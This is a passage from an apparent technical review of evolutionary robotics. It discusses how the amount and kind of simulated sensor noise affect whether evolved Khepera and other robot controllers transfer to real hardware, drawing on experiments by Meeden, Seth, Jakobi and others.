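The difference arises because simulated sensor noise changes what the robot does. Pagliuca and Nolfi distinguish errors in measuring fitness from variation in the conditions a controller faces. If random numbers were added only to the final score, they would cause the simulator to rank controllers wrongly, but no controller could use them to drive better. Sensor noise also makes scores vary, but it does so by changing the network's inputs, so controllers can evolve to depend on it.

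The Sussex marks for quality and correspondence partly separate these effects. The lower quality marks with doubled noise could be due to poor selection, which more trials might have improved, but more trials would not have raised the correspondence marks.

Researchers can make the same distinction with a finished controller before they put it on a robot. If its score drops over many more trials in the same simulator, the earlier score was due to luck. If the score holds up in those trials but drops when the noise level changes, the controller depends on a particular amount of noise.

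## Noise that several sensors share

Simulators of the time usually drew a separate random number for each sensor, so one reading could be too high while its neighbour was too low. Meeden found that neighbouring sensors on a real robot often fluctuated together. She then evolved Khepera controllers in simulation with and without such shared noise. Those evolved with shared noise ended up performing slightly better on the robot, but the difference was clear at only one of two noise levels, and only after the controllers had evolved further on the robot. The simulations with shared noise also had less noise per sensor, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

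### Recordings of light, video and sonar

Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart and read both once a second for a minute. Each had its own battery and its own Handy Board, a small robot controller, so a fluctuating power supply could not affect both sensors at once.

| Lighting | Correlation between the two sensors |
|---|---|
| 75-watt bulb, one foot away | 5% |
| 75-watt bulb, two feet away | 85% |
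| Room light, overhead lamps on | 76% |
| Room light, lamps off and shades drawn | 98% |

A correlation of 100% would mean that the two readings rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0% would mean that they had no straight-line relation. In both pairs of conditions, the correlation was higher when there was less light. The readings also varied more when the bulb was further away. Meeden did not identify the cause. A flickering lamp would change both readings together, but that alone would not explain why the correlation almost disappeared close to the bulb.

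Sixty readings are enough to show that the high values did not arise by chance. Two unrelated series of that length typically have a correlation of about 13%, positive or negative, so 5% is indistinguishable from zero, while 76% is far outside that range. In Meeden's plot of two simulated sensors with independent noise, the correlation was 29% by chance. This reasoning assumes that each reading is unrelated to the previous one. If both sensors drifted slowly during the minute, they could correlate strongly even if they drifted for different reasons.

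Correlated noise was weaker or rarer in the other sensors. Meeden pointed the camera of a Pioneer, a larger wheeled robot, at the corner of a room and compared the blue values of two adjacent pixels. Their correlation was 37% when the fluorescent lights were on and 14% when they were off, the opposite of the pattern in the light sensors. The Pioneer's sonar readings hardly varied when the robot stood still in front of a closed door. Where they did vary, two of the sensors were 65% correlated.

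Meeden suggested that sonar may be less noisy because it measures a signal it produces itself. The Khepera's infrared proximity sensors also emit their own signal, so shared noise may matter less for avoiding obstacles than for following a light. Meeden chose a light task for her experiment because the light sensors showed the strongest correlations.

### One value for the group and one for each sensor

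Meeden's model divides the noise into a shared part and an independent part. The programmer first decides which sensors belong to a group, usually neighbours of the same type. At each time step, the simulator then calculates the readings as follows:

1. It finds a base reading for each sensor, for example from the distance to the lamp.
2. It averages the base readings of the group and draws one random number within a set percentage of that average. This is the shared noise.
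3. It draws another random number for each sensor, within a set percentage of that sensor's own base reading. This is the independent noise.
4. It adds the shared number and the sensor's own number to each base reading.

Suppose three sensors have base readings of 100, 110 and 120, with 3% shared and 2% independent noise. The average reading is 110, so the shared noise lies between −3.3 and 3.3. If it is 3, and the independent noise is −1, 0 and 1, the final readings are 102, 113 and 124. All three are too high, by 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

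The ratio of shared to independent noise determines the correlation between sensors. For sensors with equal base readings, the correlation is d²/(d² + i²), where d is the shared percentage and i the independent one. This gives 94% for 8% shared and 2% independent noise, and 6% when the percentages are reversed. Meeden's two sample runs with these settings had correlations of 96% and 14%.

### Averaging sensors and comparing them

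Shared noise changes which strategies work well. A controller can reduce independent noise by averaging readings from several sensors, because some errors cancel. Averaging does little against an error that all the sensors share, but subtracting one reading from another removes it.

If a left and a right sensor each have noise with a standard deviation of 10, the typical errors in their average and their difference are as follows.

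| Correlation | Error in the average | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 85% | 9.6 | 5.5 |

If the noise on the real left and right sensors is 85% correlated but the simulator draws it separately for each, the difference between their readings is more than twice as noisy in simulation as on the robot. Evolution may then select against a controller that steers by comparing the two sides, even if it would work well on the robot. The average of the two readings, however, is less noisy in simulation, so a controller that depends on it may perform worse on the robot.

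Meeden also thought that the correlations contain information that a physical robot could exploit but a simulated one never receives. The simulator would then lack something useful, whereas the exploits in the Sussex experiment depended on features that only the simulator had.

### Keeping a Khepera pointed at a lamp

In Meeden's experiment, the Khepera could only turn in place. It had to face a light while turning continually, and every five time steps a random change of heading disturbed its aim. Each test lasted 60 time steps.

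The controller used the six front sensors in their light-measuring mode, where 0 is the brightest reading and 525 the darkest. The score at each step was the product of three factors:

- balance, which is 1 minus the difference between the average left and right readings, divided by 525
- intensity, which is 1 minus the average of the two front readings, divided by 525
- turning, which is 0 if the robot stands still and 1 otherwise.

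For example, if the left sensors average 220, the right ones 200 and the front pair 60, the balance is 0.96 and the intensity 0.89. A turning robot then scores 0.85. The score is calculated from the sensor readings, so simulated noise affects it directly as well as through the robot's movements.

The neural network had six inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. One output chose left or right, and the other set the strength of the turn from 0 to 9. Each controller was a string of 20 numbers, made up of 16 weights and four thresholds. The network had no feedback connections, so it could combine readings from different sensors within one time step but could not average readings over time.

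To evolve the strings, the program repeatedly picked two at random and replaced the worse one with an altered copy of the better. Each number in the copy changed by a random amount of up to 1 in either direction. A run had five stages:

1. Evolve 25 random controllers in the simulator for 50 generations.
2. Test the best one in the simulator.
3. Test the same controller on the real Khepera.
4. Evolve ten altered copies of it on the Khepera for five generations.
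5. Test the best controller from stage 4 on the Khepera.

Meeden ran all five stages ten times for each kind of noise, at two overall levels. At the 5% level, she compared 5% independent noise with a mixture of 3% shared and 2% independent noise. At the 10% level, the mixture was 5% shared and 5% independent noise. She chose a nearly equal split as a compromise between bright and dark conditions.

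She had measured the correlations on the Handy Board's light sensors and did not report measurements of the Khepera's sensors. She also assumed the two noise levels, whereas the Sussex test had achieved its best transfer with measured noise. The experiment therefore compares two plausible kinds of noise but does not establish that either matched the robot's.

### A small advantage after further evolution

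At the 5% level, both kinds of noise gave almost the same fitness in simulation. Fitness fell sharply when the controllers moved to the real Khepera. It fell further for those evolved with independent noise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

After five generations on the robot, both groups had recovered most of the loss. In the final test, controllers that began with shared noise scored 0.795 on average and those that began with independent noise scored 0.763, a significant difference (p < 0.05). At the 10% level, controllers that began with either kind of noise performed similarly.

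The gap of 0.032 is small in practical terms. If the left and right readings were perfectly balanced, the gap would correspond to a difference of about 17 units in the front sensors, on a scale of 525. The gap also appeared only after evolution had continued on the robot, which makes it harder to attribute to the simulator.

Meeden made four comparisons between the two kinds of noise, at two points of transfer (before and after evolution on the robot) and two noise levels. If shared noise had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach p < 0.05 about 19% of the time. She reported only that p was below 0.05, so readers cannot tell whether the result would meet a stricter threshold.

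Evolution in the simulator was also faster with shared noise at the 5% level. The best controller appeared after 35.0 generations on average, compared with 42.8 with independent noise, also a significant difference. Evolution would be expected to speed up if the mixture simply contained less noise, because ranking controllers by score would then be more reliable.

### The mixture contained less noise

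The mixtures did contain less noise, though Meeden did not include the calculation that shows this. Her random numbers were uniformly distributed, and a uniform number between −w and w has a variance of w²/3. When independent random numbers are added, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances. For a sensor whose reading equals the group average, 3% shared and 2% independent noise therefore have a combined variance proportional to 3² + 2² = 13. The variance of 5% independent noise is proportional to 5² = 25, nearly twice as much.

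The next table adds the final scores on the robot.

| Simulator | Shared | Independent | Variance, with 5% independent as 1 | Final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% mixture | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.795 |
| 10% mixture | 5% | 5% | 2 | 0.770 |
| 5% independent | 0% | 5% | 1 | 0.763 |
| 10% independent | 0% | 10% | 4 | 0.757 |

Meeden took this ranking to suggest that the mixture was more realistic than independent noise, and that 5% noise was more realistic than 10%. But the ranking also follows the amount of independent noise, which was 2% for the best score, 5% for the middle two and 10% for the worst. The middle two differed only in that one also had 5% shared noise, and their scores are just 0.007 apart. Reducing the independent noise could therefore explain most of the mixture's advantage, but the four averages are too close together to settle the matter.

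Independent noise matters particularly in this task because the robot has to balance its left sensor readings against its right ones. If all six sensors belong to one group, the shared number is the same on both sides and cancels when the controller compares them. When readings are about 200, the typical error in the difference between the left and right averages is 4.7 units with 5% independent noise and 1.9 units with the mixture.

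The mixture changed the noise by different amounts on different sensors. The shared noise depends on the group's average reading, so it is large relative to the low reading of a brightly lit sensor. A front sensor that reads 100 in a group averaging 250 would receive shared noise of up to 7.5 units either way, compared with up to 5 units under 5% independent noise. When the robot faced the lamp, the mixture may therefore have made the front sensors noisier and the side sensors less noisy.

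### Controls that would separate kind from amount

A fair test would keep the variance of each sensor's noise the same and change only how much of the noise the sensors share. For similar readings, independent noise of 3.6% has the same variance as a mixture of 3% shared and 2% independent noise. If controllers evolved with the mixture still did better than those evolved with 3.6% independent noise, sharing would be the more likely reason. The experimenter could also raise the mixture to 4.2% shared and 2.8% independent noise, which matches the variance of 5% independent noise.

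A simulator with only 2% independent noise would test whether the shared noise helps at all. If this simulator worked as well as the one with the mixture, using less noise would explain Meeden's result. All these tests should compare the controllers as soon as they reach the robot, before any further evolution.

It would also help to record the Khepera's own light sensors in the room where the robot will run. The correlation ranged from 5% to 98% in Meeden's recordings, so a fixed split between shared and independent noise would be wrong in some lighting. Redrawing the split for each trial would follow Jakobi's advice to vary uncertain features between trials, and would keep controllers from depending on one particular correlation.

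### Noise that lasts longer than one time step

Meeden's simulator redraws the shared noise at every step, so the noise is correlated across sensors but not over time. Real disturbances can last longer than one step. Meeden and Kumar (1998), in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics*, describe an earlier case in which neural-network controllers trained in simulation always did better on the real robot than in the simulator. The suspected reason was that noise affected the real robot only occasionally but the simulated one constantly.

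Recent work tests such effects on more complex robots. In *NeuRIO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate where several robots are relative to one another, using cameras, radio measurements of distance, and motion sensors. Their simulator included lasting failures, such as a camera losing sight of the other robots for half a second to a minute. They then trained another version with failures that occurred independently in each frame.

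On 24 recordings from real robots, the typical position error was 14.1 cm with lasting failures and 23.7 cm with independent ones. The difference was small in simple conditions (8.0 cm versus 8.7 cm) but much larger with ten robots (14.6 cm versus 34.4 cm).

Independent failures almost never produce a long interruption. If a camera misses a sixth of all frames, each independently, the chance that ten particular frames in a row are missing is about one in 60 million, and ten frames last only a fifth of a second at 50 frames per second. A network trained with independent failures therefore gets almost no practice in continuing without the camera. Li and colleagues do not report whether both simulators lost the same total number of frames, so the amount of missing data may have changed along with its timing.

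Their simulator also included an error similar to Meeden's shared noise. Each radio device had a fixed error of up to 5 cm, which affected all its distance measurements for the whole sequence. Removing this and the other radio errors from the simulator, except ordinary noise and lost signals, raised the position error only from 14.1 to 14.6 cm. Errors that persist or affect several measurements are therefore not always important for transfer. Unlike a Khepera controller, the network only estimated positions and did not steer, so its mistakes could not change its next readings.

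Whether noise persisted from frame to frame also mattered for a robot that does steer. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* describes a simulator that generates the robot's sensor images from a random input. In this 2026 study, the real robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials after training in the normal simulator, but in only 55 of 100 after training in a version that drew a new random input for every frame.

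Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, tested a lasting sensor error on a humanoid robot that performs a Japanese festival dance. The robot's estimate of its own position can drift. One controller had trained with noise that changed at every step. Its successor continued training with added errors in position (up to 15 cm), orientation and speed that stayed fixed throughout each simulated episode. Averaging over time cannot remove a fixed error, so the successor had to rely less on the position estimate.

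The successor scored lower in simulation, about 35 compared with the earlier controller's 40, but danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a safety rope. The earlier controller had completed the dance only on a foam mat, with people steadying the robot by hand. This is weak evidence, because Shehata documents only one trial of the successor and two of the earlier controller, on different floors, and the successor had also trained for longer and with more noise in total.

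Later versions trained without the fixed error, and they completed the whole dance after Shehata had made the movements gentler. They had started from the successor's weights, so the successor's training may still have helped them. In one performance of nearly ten minutes, the robot stayed upright but ended about 1.5 m behind where it had started. Shehata attributed this to the controller following its drifting position estimate, and proposed restoring the fixed error in training as the next experiment.

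## High noise in an evolved homing task

Seth (1998), in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, evolved Khepera controllers for a homing task, some in a very noisy simulator and some in one with almost no noise. The high-noise controllers worked on the real robot without adjustment, and the low-noise ones did not. High noise also made evolution faster and produced robots that used more of their sensors. In the Sussex experiment, doubled noise gave worse results than measured noise. The two findings may not conflict, because Seth compared only two conditions, and his quieter simulator was probably less noisy than the real world.

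### The charging corner

Seth took the task from Floreano and Mondada's ten-day experiment, which evolved controllers on a real Khepera robot. They put the robot in a 40 by 45 cm arena in a dark room. A 25 cm tower with 15 small lamps stood in one corner, and they painted the floor beneath it black out to about 8 cm. A full simulated battery lasted 50 time steps. Driving onto the black area recharged it at once, and no run lasted more than 150 steps.

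At each step, the robot scored V(1 − I), the corridor formula without its straightness factor. It scored nothing while on the black area. Floreano and Mondada added up the scores and divided by 150, however long the robot had run. Recharging therefore raised the result only indirectly, by giving the robot more steps in which to score. A robot that averaged 0.6 per step would score 0.2 if its battery ran out after 50 steps, but 0.56 if it recharged in time and scored on 140 of the 150 steps.

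The network had twelve inputs: eight proximity sensors, two ambient light sensors, a floor sensor and the battery level. These fed five hidden units with feedback connections, and the hidden units drove the two wheels. Evolution had to set 102 numbers, including one threshold for each hidden and output unit, compared with 20 in the corridor experiment.

After 240 generations, the best controller returned to charge when its battery had fallen to about a tenth, enough for about five more steps. With a full battery it avoided the charging area, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. When Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps, the robot drove much as before until its battery ran low. It then circled in the middle of the arena, probably searching for the light.

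### Three rough look-up tables

Seth's simulator was much cruder than the earlier Khepera simulators. It used one table of approximate readings for the robot's eight infrared sensors at a single distance from a long flat wall, for several orientations of the robot. Seth scaled these readings linearly for other distances, whereas Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had recorded readings at 20 distances. In a corner, the simulator calculated a set of readings for each wall and kept the higher value for each sensor.

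Linear scaling can be far from the real response. Jakobi and colleagues fitted an equation to their measurements, and a straight line between its values at 3 and 5 cm from a wall is about 50% higher than the equation's value at 4 cm.

The second table held the angle of each sensor relative to the robot's centre line, which the simulator used to work out whether the lamp was within a light sensor's angle of acceptance. The third table held the robot's change of position at one speed for several headings, and the simulator scaled these values for other speeds. Seth followed Jakobi's method of minimal simulation, which models only the features a controller needs and makes everything else unreliable.

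### Noise within and between trials

The high-noise simulator varied many things at once.

| When it changed | What varied |
|---|---|
| During a trial | Infrared, light and floor readings; the robot's position, heading and rate of turning |
| After a collision | The robot's position near the wall, its heading and its speed |
| Between trials | Arena size; radius of the charging area; the light sensors' angle of acceptance; the strength of the infrared, background infrared and ambient light noise |

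In the low-noise simulator, nothing in the last row varied and the noise within trials was very low.

When a robot hit a wall, the simulator moved it to a random spot close by and changed its heading and speed by large random amounts, instead of calculating how it would bounce. A controller could therefore not use a collision to put the robot on a useful course.

The strength of the sensor noise also varied between trials, so a controller that depended on strong noise, like the jittering Sussex light seeker, would do badly in trials with weaker noise.

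Seth set the position noise in centimetres and the heading noise in radians, and did not compare either with noise measured on a Khepera. His high noise level therefore cannot be placed on the Sussex scale of zero, measured and doubled noise.

Each evaluation had twelve trials, compared with two in the Sussex test. If the trials vary independently, the extra trials reduce the chance variation in a controller's average score by a factor of about 2.4, so selection could tolerate more noise.

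The extra trials may have had much less effect in the low-noise simulator. Seth does not list the robot's starting position among the things that varied between trials. If it was also fixed, the twelve low-noise trials were nearly identical, and a controller that succeeded in one would usually succeed in all of them.

### Transfer to a real arena

For the real tests, Seth built an arena from wooden walls and balanced a torch at one corner. The fittest controllers evolved with high noise drove real Kheperas along paths very similar to the simulated ones. The robots occasionally hit a wall, but they usually recovered and reached the charging area when they needed to.

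The low-noise controllers did not transfer effectively. Seth reports neither success rates nor the number of controllers he tried, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Some controllers transferred even from such rough tables, which gives some support to the idea of an envelope of noise. Seth's simulator had larger errors than the Sussex one, and heavy noise may have stopped controllers from relying on those errors. He did not run the same tables with moderate noise, so a smaller amount might have worked equally well.

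### Removing the charging area, the light and the walls

Seth then compared six robots evolved with high noise with six evolved with low noise. He tested both groups in simulation with little noise, as the low-noise robots had evolved, so only the high-noise robots faced less noise than they had evolved with.

| Test | High-noise robots | Low-noise robots |
|---|---|---|
| Normal arena | Returned repeatedly to charge | Returned repeatedly to charge |
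| Black area removed | Drove to the corner and searched around it | Drove as before |
| Light removed | Drove fairly straight, then circled | Drove as before |

The low-noise controllers drove the robot in straight lines and turned it when it met a wall. In a predictable arena, that was enough to bring it back to the charging area from time to time. The high-noise controllers also made the real Khepera search and circle when Seth changed the real arena in the same ways.

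All six robots in each group behaved alike. If noise had no effect on which behaviour evolved, six robots with one behaviour and six with the other would split exactly by noise level only about once in 460 times. This figure assumes that each robot came from a separate evolutionary run, which Seth does not state.

A fixed route depends on accurate turns. Floreano and Mondada's robot generally made three or four turns before it headed for the charging area. If each turn has a random error of 5 degrees, as in the example of the ninety-degree turner, a robot that drives 40 cm after four turns typically arrives about 7 cm to one side of its target. The charging area extends only 8 cm from the corner, so the robot would often miss it.

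Changing the size of the arena has a similar effect. If the robot approaches a wall at 45 degrees and turns through 90 degrees, moving the wall back by 5 cm shifts the rest of its path sideways by 7 cm. A robot that steers by the lamp can correct both kinds of error, because the lamp marks the target corner wherever the walls are.

In a further test, Seth removed the walls and extended the charging area into a full circle around the light. He tested one low-noise robot and one high-noise robot. The low-noise robot could not turn without a wall to react to, and it reached the charging area only once in all its runs. The high-noise robot also did worse than usual, but it succeeded considerably more often and sometimes returned more than once in the same run.

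### Which inputs the networks used

Seth also sent short bursts of activity into the networks' inputs and recorded which hidden units responded. In the high-noise robots, significantly more hidden units responded to the light sensors and to a low battery. The low-noise robots seemed to rely more on the infrared sensors, but that difference was not significant.

The evidence that the high-noise robots used the floor sensor is less direct. Seth removed the black area, which changed the floor reading but also prevented the battery from recharging. The robots may have stayed near the lamp because their batteries were low, whether or not they detected the missing paint.

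Seth called the high-noise behaviour and networks more complex. All the networks had the same structure, so the added complexity lay in combining more kinds of input. Examining the networks as well as the paths was useful because complicated behaviour can come from a simple mechanism. Seth later made this point in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, using Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, whose winding path results from a simple rule for avoiding clumps of sand.

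### Faster evolution

Seth compared the speed of evolution by plotting how long the fittest robot of each generation lived, for many runs of up to 500 generations. Low-noise runs eventually produced equally fit robots, but high-noise runs reached the maximum lifetime much sooner. He did not report an average number of generations or a significance test. Single runs can differ a lot in this task. Floreano and Mondada's first run took 240 generations, and a second, with different starting weights, reached a similar performance in 150.

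The two sets of curves also come from different simulators. Random movement can carry a robot with a poor controller across the charging area, and a random change of heading after a collision can free a robot stuck against the wall. Either could lengthen lifetimes in the noisy simulator before any controller could find the lamp. A fairer comparison would test the best controller of each generation from both groups in the same simulated arena and count the generations each group took to reach a given lifetime.

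Such accidents could explain a faster start, but probably not the end result, because the high-noise controllers still found the charging area in quiet simulations and on the real robot, where random movement helped them much less.

### Seth's explanation

Seth suggested that noise changes the fitness landscape, an imaginary surface on which each point is a possible controller and the height is its fitness. His populations quickly became genetically similar, so each moved across the landscape more or less as a group. Such a group can get stuck on a low peak if every path to a higher one leads through a valley.

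Seth compared noise with learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had shown that learning during an individual's life can smooth a sharp peak in the fitness landscape, an example of the Baldwin effect. An individual born close to a solution can learn the rest and score well, so selection favours being born close. Seth speculated informally that noise might smooth the landscape in a similar way, and might also remove some peaks completely, including the one for driving straight and turning at walls.

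To see how the smoothing could work, suppose a robot reaches the charging area only if its last turn is within 5 degrees of the correct angle, and that noise, when present, adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

| Average error in the evolved turn | Success without noise | Success with noise | Expected successes in 12 noisy trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 68% | 8.2 |
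| 8° | 0% | 27% | 3.2 |
| 12° | 0% | 8% | 1.0 |

Without noise, the controllers that are 8 and 12 degrees off both fail every time, so selection cannot favour the better one. With noise, the better one succeeds about three times as often as the other, so evolution can improve the turn gradually. If each controller had only two noisy trials, both would fail every trial 45% of the time, and selection again could not favour the better one. With twelve trials each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

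The same noise reduces the success rate of the perfect fixed turn from 100% to 68%. A controller that steers by the lamp and succeeds 90% of the time would do worse than the fixed turn in a simulator without noise, but better in one with this noise.

Seth's noise made scores less reliable, but it also changed which controllers were truly better, so the faster evolution in his experiment is consistent with the finding that noisy scores weaken selection.

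### Amount and kind changed together

The high-noise simulator had stronger noise within trials and also varied the arena, the light sensors and the noise level between trials. Either the stronger noise or the variation between trials could have made fixed routes fail. Separating their effects would need two more sets of runs, one with strong noise in an unchanging arena and one with little noise in an arena that changed between trials.

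Seth had reason to expect the difference to matter. In *A Cybernetic Perspective on the Role of Noise* (1999), he studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. He found that how noise affected the evolution of strategies depended critically on where it entered.

Noise also has to leave some useful cue intact. In his later discussion of environmental complexity, Seth cites two requirements from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith for thinking to be useful to an organism. Conditions that affect the organism must vary, and something it can observe must remain a stable guide to them. Seth's homing simulator met both requirements, because the size of the arena varied while the lamp always marked the charging corner. If the lamp had moved to a random corner in each trial, following it would usually have led the robot to the wrong place,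 and more noise of that kind would have favoured ignoring the light.

The most important missing condition is a realistic noise level. Floreano and Mondada's controllers evolved with exactly the real robot's noise, and the best one circled when the light was off, as Seth's high-noise robots did. Realistic noise may therefore be enough for evolution to find the light-following strategy. The low-noise controllers failed on the robot, which suggests that their simulator was too predictable but does not show that the high-noise simulator needed so much noise. Seth planned to compare two noise levels that were both high enough for successful transfer.

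Seth also did not claim that this behaviour can evolve only with noise. The fitness function rewarded fast driving and a long life no matter how the robot achieved them, so in the quiet simulator a fixed route could score as well as following the light. He accepted that a more specific fitness function might produce the more complex behaviour without noise.

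## Was there a right amount of noise?

The experiments of the 1990s led to three different recommendations. The Sussex group had its best results when simulated noise matched the real noise, Grefenstette and colleagues preferred too much noise to too little, and Seth succeeded with a great deal of noise. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared different noise levels and judged their results differently.

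### The cases side by side

| Experiment | Robot | Sensor model | Where noise entered | Levels tried | Trials per evaluation | Measure of transfer | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and colleagues | Simulated aircraft | True values in coarse steps | Sensors | None; 10% of sensor range | 20 | Escapes in a second simulator | Same as target; if unsure, 10% |
| Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor | Lego robot | Grid map of the floor | – | None; some | – | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Some |
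| Jakobi and colleagues | Khepera | Equations fitted to measurements | Sensors and motors | None; measured; doubled | 2 | Marks for similar behaviour | Measured |
| Seth | Khepera | Three rough tables | Sensors, movement and collisions; also arena and noise level between trials | Very low; high | 12 | Performing the task on the robot | High |
| Meeden | Khepera, turning in place | Calculated light readings | Sensors | 5% and 10%, independent or partly shared | – | Fitness on the robot after further evolution | 5%, partly shared |

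The "conservative" noise of Miglino, Lund and Nolfi is not in the table because its level is unknown.

Three of the five experiments compared little or no noise with only one higher level, so they cannot show which level is best. Suppose controllers evolved at different noise levels had the following success rates on a real robot, where a noise level of 1 equals the measured noise.

| Simulated noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
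|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the robot | 40% | 65% | 80% | 65% | 45% |

Laboratories could report their results correctly and still reach different conclusions about noise, depending on which levels they tested. A laboratory that tried no noise and twice the real level would recommend generous noise. One that tried no noise and four times the real level would find that even very heavy noise was better than none. One that tried no noise, the real level and twice the real level would recommend matching the real level.

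The measure of transfer also affects which noise level looks best. Jakobi and colleagues scored how closely the robot's behaviour resembled the simulation. Five of their doubled-noise controllers moved less erratically on the robot than in the simulator, which counts against them as a match but could be an improvement if the aim is to drive around without hitting anything. Seth asked only whether the robot kept returning to charge, so moving more smoothly on the robot than in simulation would not have counted against a controller.

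Seth used twelve trials per evaluation, compared with two in the Sussex test, and the extra trials may also have allowed selection to work despite more noise. But the tasks, simulators and measures differed as well, so the table cannot show how much the extra trials contributed.

Seth's tables were also much rougher than the Sussex equations, so his simulator had more errors for noise to cover. Matching the real noise makes sense for a group that has an accurate simulator, runs few trials and wants to predict the robot's movements. Heavy noise makes more sense with a rough simulator, many trials and a task the robot can perform in several ways. Erring towards too much noise is a reasonable precaution if the alternative is none, which is the only alternative the missile experiment tested.

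### Jakobi's objection

By 1997, Jakobi thought searching for a correct level of noise was a poor basis for building simulators. He described a consensus that controllers transfer if the simulator is carefully built, validated and contains "the right amount of noise", and objected that this did not explain why some controllers transferred and others did not. Every simulator leaves out some features of the world and models the rest inaccurately. Without a theory of which errors matter, researchers cannot agree on what to include, and a simulator that one group considers validated may look like a toy world to another. Jakobi also took seriously an argument by Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff that accurate simulators of more complicated robots would take too long to run or build.

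Jakobi's alternative, which he called the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis, relies on the fact that a simulator only has to be accurate about the features a controller uses. The designer chooses a few features that are sufficient for the task, models them, and varies them slightly between trials to cover the errors in the model. Everything else varies so much between trials that a controller cannot score reliably by using it. For example, if a shortcut works in half of the variations, a controller that depends on it has less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding in ten trials in a row.

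He tested it on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. On its way to the junction, the robot passed through a beam of light from the left or right, then had to turn towards the side the light came from. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, with 72 and 80 values. It modelled how the robot moved, how its infrared sensors responded to the walls of an endless straight corridor rather than the whole maze, and how its light sensors responded to bright and ordinary light. Near the junction, where a real maze differs from a corridor, the simulated infrared readings varied randomly from trial to trial.

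According to Meyer and colleagues, controllers evolved within about 1,000 generations and performed the task well on the real Khepera. In a second experiment, Jakobi evolved controllers for the Sussex gantry robot, which used a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. These controllers also worked on the real robot, under very noisy conditions.

Both experiments show that a rough simulator with a lot of variation between trials can be enough for tasks harder than obstacle avoidance. Neither was designed to compare noise levels, so it is unclear from them how much of the variation was necessary, or how a carefully measured simulator of the same maze would have performed.

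Jakobi also became more cautious about his claim. In a report dated March 1997, he wrote that controllers which scored reliably in such a simulator were guaranteed to transfer. In the journal version, he presented the hypothesis as a method whose value depends on whether the controllers transfer, and he acknowledged that removing every regularity a controller might use can be very difficult in practice.

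### The objection and the evidence

The table supports Jakobi's complaint that researchers meant different things by "the right amount" of noise. Grefenstette and colleagues expressed noise as a percentage of the sensor's range, the Sussex group as a multiple of the noise it had measured, and Seth partly in centimetres and radians. A designer with a new robot could not directly apply a noise level from one of these experiments.

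The Sussex results are harder to fit to his view. With the same simulator, tasks and genetic algorithm, controllers transferred better when evolved with measured noise than with none or twice as much, so the amount mattered. Jakobi's answer is that controllers could depend on the doubled noise because it never varied. This fits the jittering light seeker, but no experiment in the table tested it separately. A direct test would evolve one group of controllers with doubled noise in every trial and another with a noise level that varied between trials but averaged the same.

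Jakobi's method also depends on calibration. The noise within each trial was still meant to represent the real robot's, and he suggested using an estimate of the simulator's errors to decide how much its main features should vary between trials. He wrote that transfer from a very inaccurate simulator requires "the right amount of random variation". The designer still has to choose how much variation to add, but now to account for uncertainty about the simulator as well as sensor noise.

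Suppose a designer measures a sensor's response and finds that its average reading at a certain distance is between 480 and 520, with fluctuations of about 10 units. In the simulator, the average could take a different value between 480 and 520 in each trial, with new fluctuations of 10 units at each step. Without the measurement, the designer might have to let the average vary from 300 to 700. Controllers would then have to work across a range ten times as wide, and many strategies that work on the real robot would fail in simulation.

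Jakobi himself warned that reliable controllers do not evolve if there is too much variation, which is a strong argument for calibration. Measuring the robot reduces the variation needed, leaving more room for variation in features the designer cannot measure.

Jakobi's approach also limits what evolution can discover, because controllers can use only the features that the designer thought to include in the simulator. Floreano and Mondada's robot learned to drive with its six-sensor side in front because evolution took place on real hardware. In a minimal simulation, this solution could evolve only if the designer had modelled the sensors in enough detail. Jakobi saw the limitation as an advantage, because it also kept controllers from depending on accidental details of one laboratory.

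### Measuring transfer during evolution

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *The Transferability Approach*, compared their own method with one that used noise. They evolved controllers for navigation on an e-puck and for walking on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Their method ran a few controllers on the real robot during evolution, measured how much their behaviour differed from that in simulation, and used those measurements to estimate how well other controllers would transfer. Selection then favoured controllers with both high fitness and good estimated transfer.

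They compared their method with others, including one based on Jakobi's minimal simulations. Their method found efficient controllers that transferred well to both robots after only about ten tests on the physical machine.

The comparison was between adding noise and measuring the simulator's error directly, so it provides little evidence about which noise level is best. Measuring the error does offer a way around that question. If a few real tests can identify the kinds of behaviour that the simulator gets wrong, evolution can avoid them without making the whole simulator less predictable. This approach requires access to the robot during evolution and a chosen measure of the difference between simulated and real behaviour.

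### How much variation evolution can tolerate

In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) directly measured how variation affects the ranking of controllers. They evolved neural networks for five simulated walking or jumping robots, including a humanoid, while varying the robots' starting postures and adding noise to the motor commands at every step. They ran each condition ten times, but only in simulation, so the results don't cover transfer to a real robot.

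To measure misranking, they evaluated the whole population twice in every generation and compared each controller's rank in the two evaluations. They divided the average change in rank by the largest possible change. The result is 0 if variation has no effect on the ranking and about 0.333 if the ranking is random.

With the wider variation in starting posture, 0.1 radians, the ranking of controllers was 25% of the way from random to perfectly repeatable for the one-legged hopper and only 3% for the humanoid. In the hopper's population of 40, a controller's rank therefore changed by about 10 places between two evaluations, compared with 13 if ranks were random. In the humanoid's population of 500, it changed by about 161 places, compared with 166 if ranks were random.

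The humanoid did not learn to walk in those conditions. When Carvalho and Nolfi reduced the variation to 0.03 radians, it learned to walk in most runs. Averaging more trials while keeping the wider variation also improved its performance significantly. Both findings suggest that misranking was the main problem. The other four robots learned to move effectively with the wider variation, even though their rankings were also unreliable.
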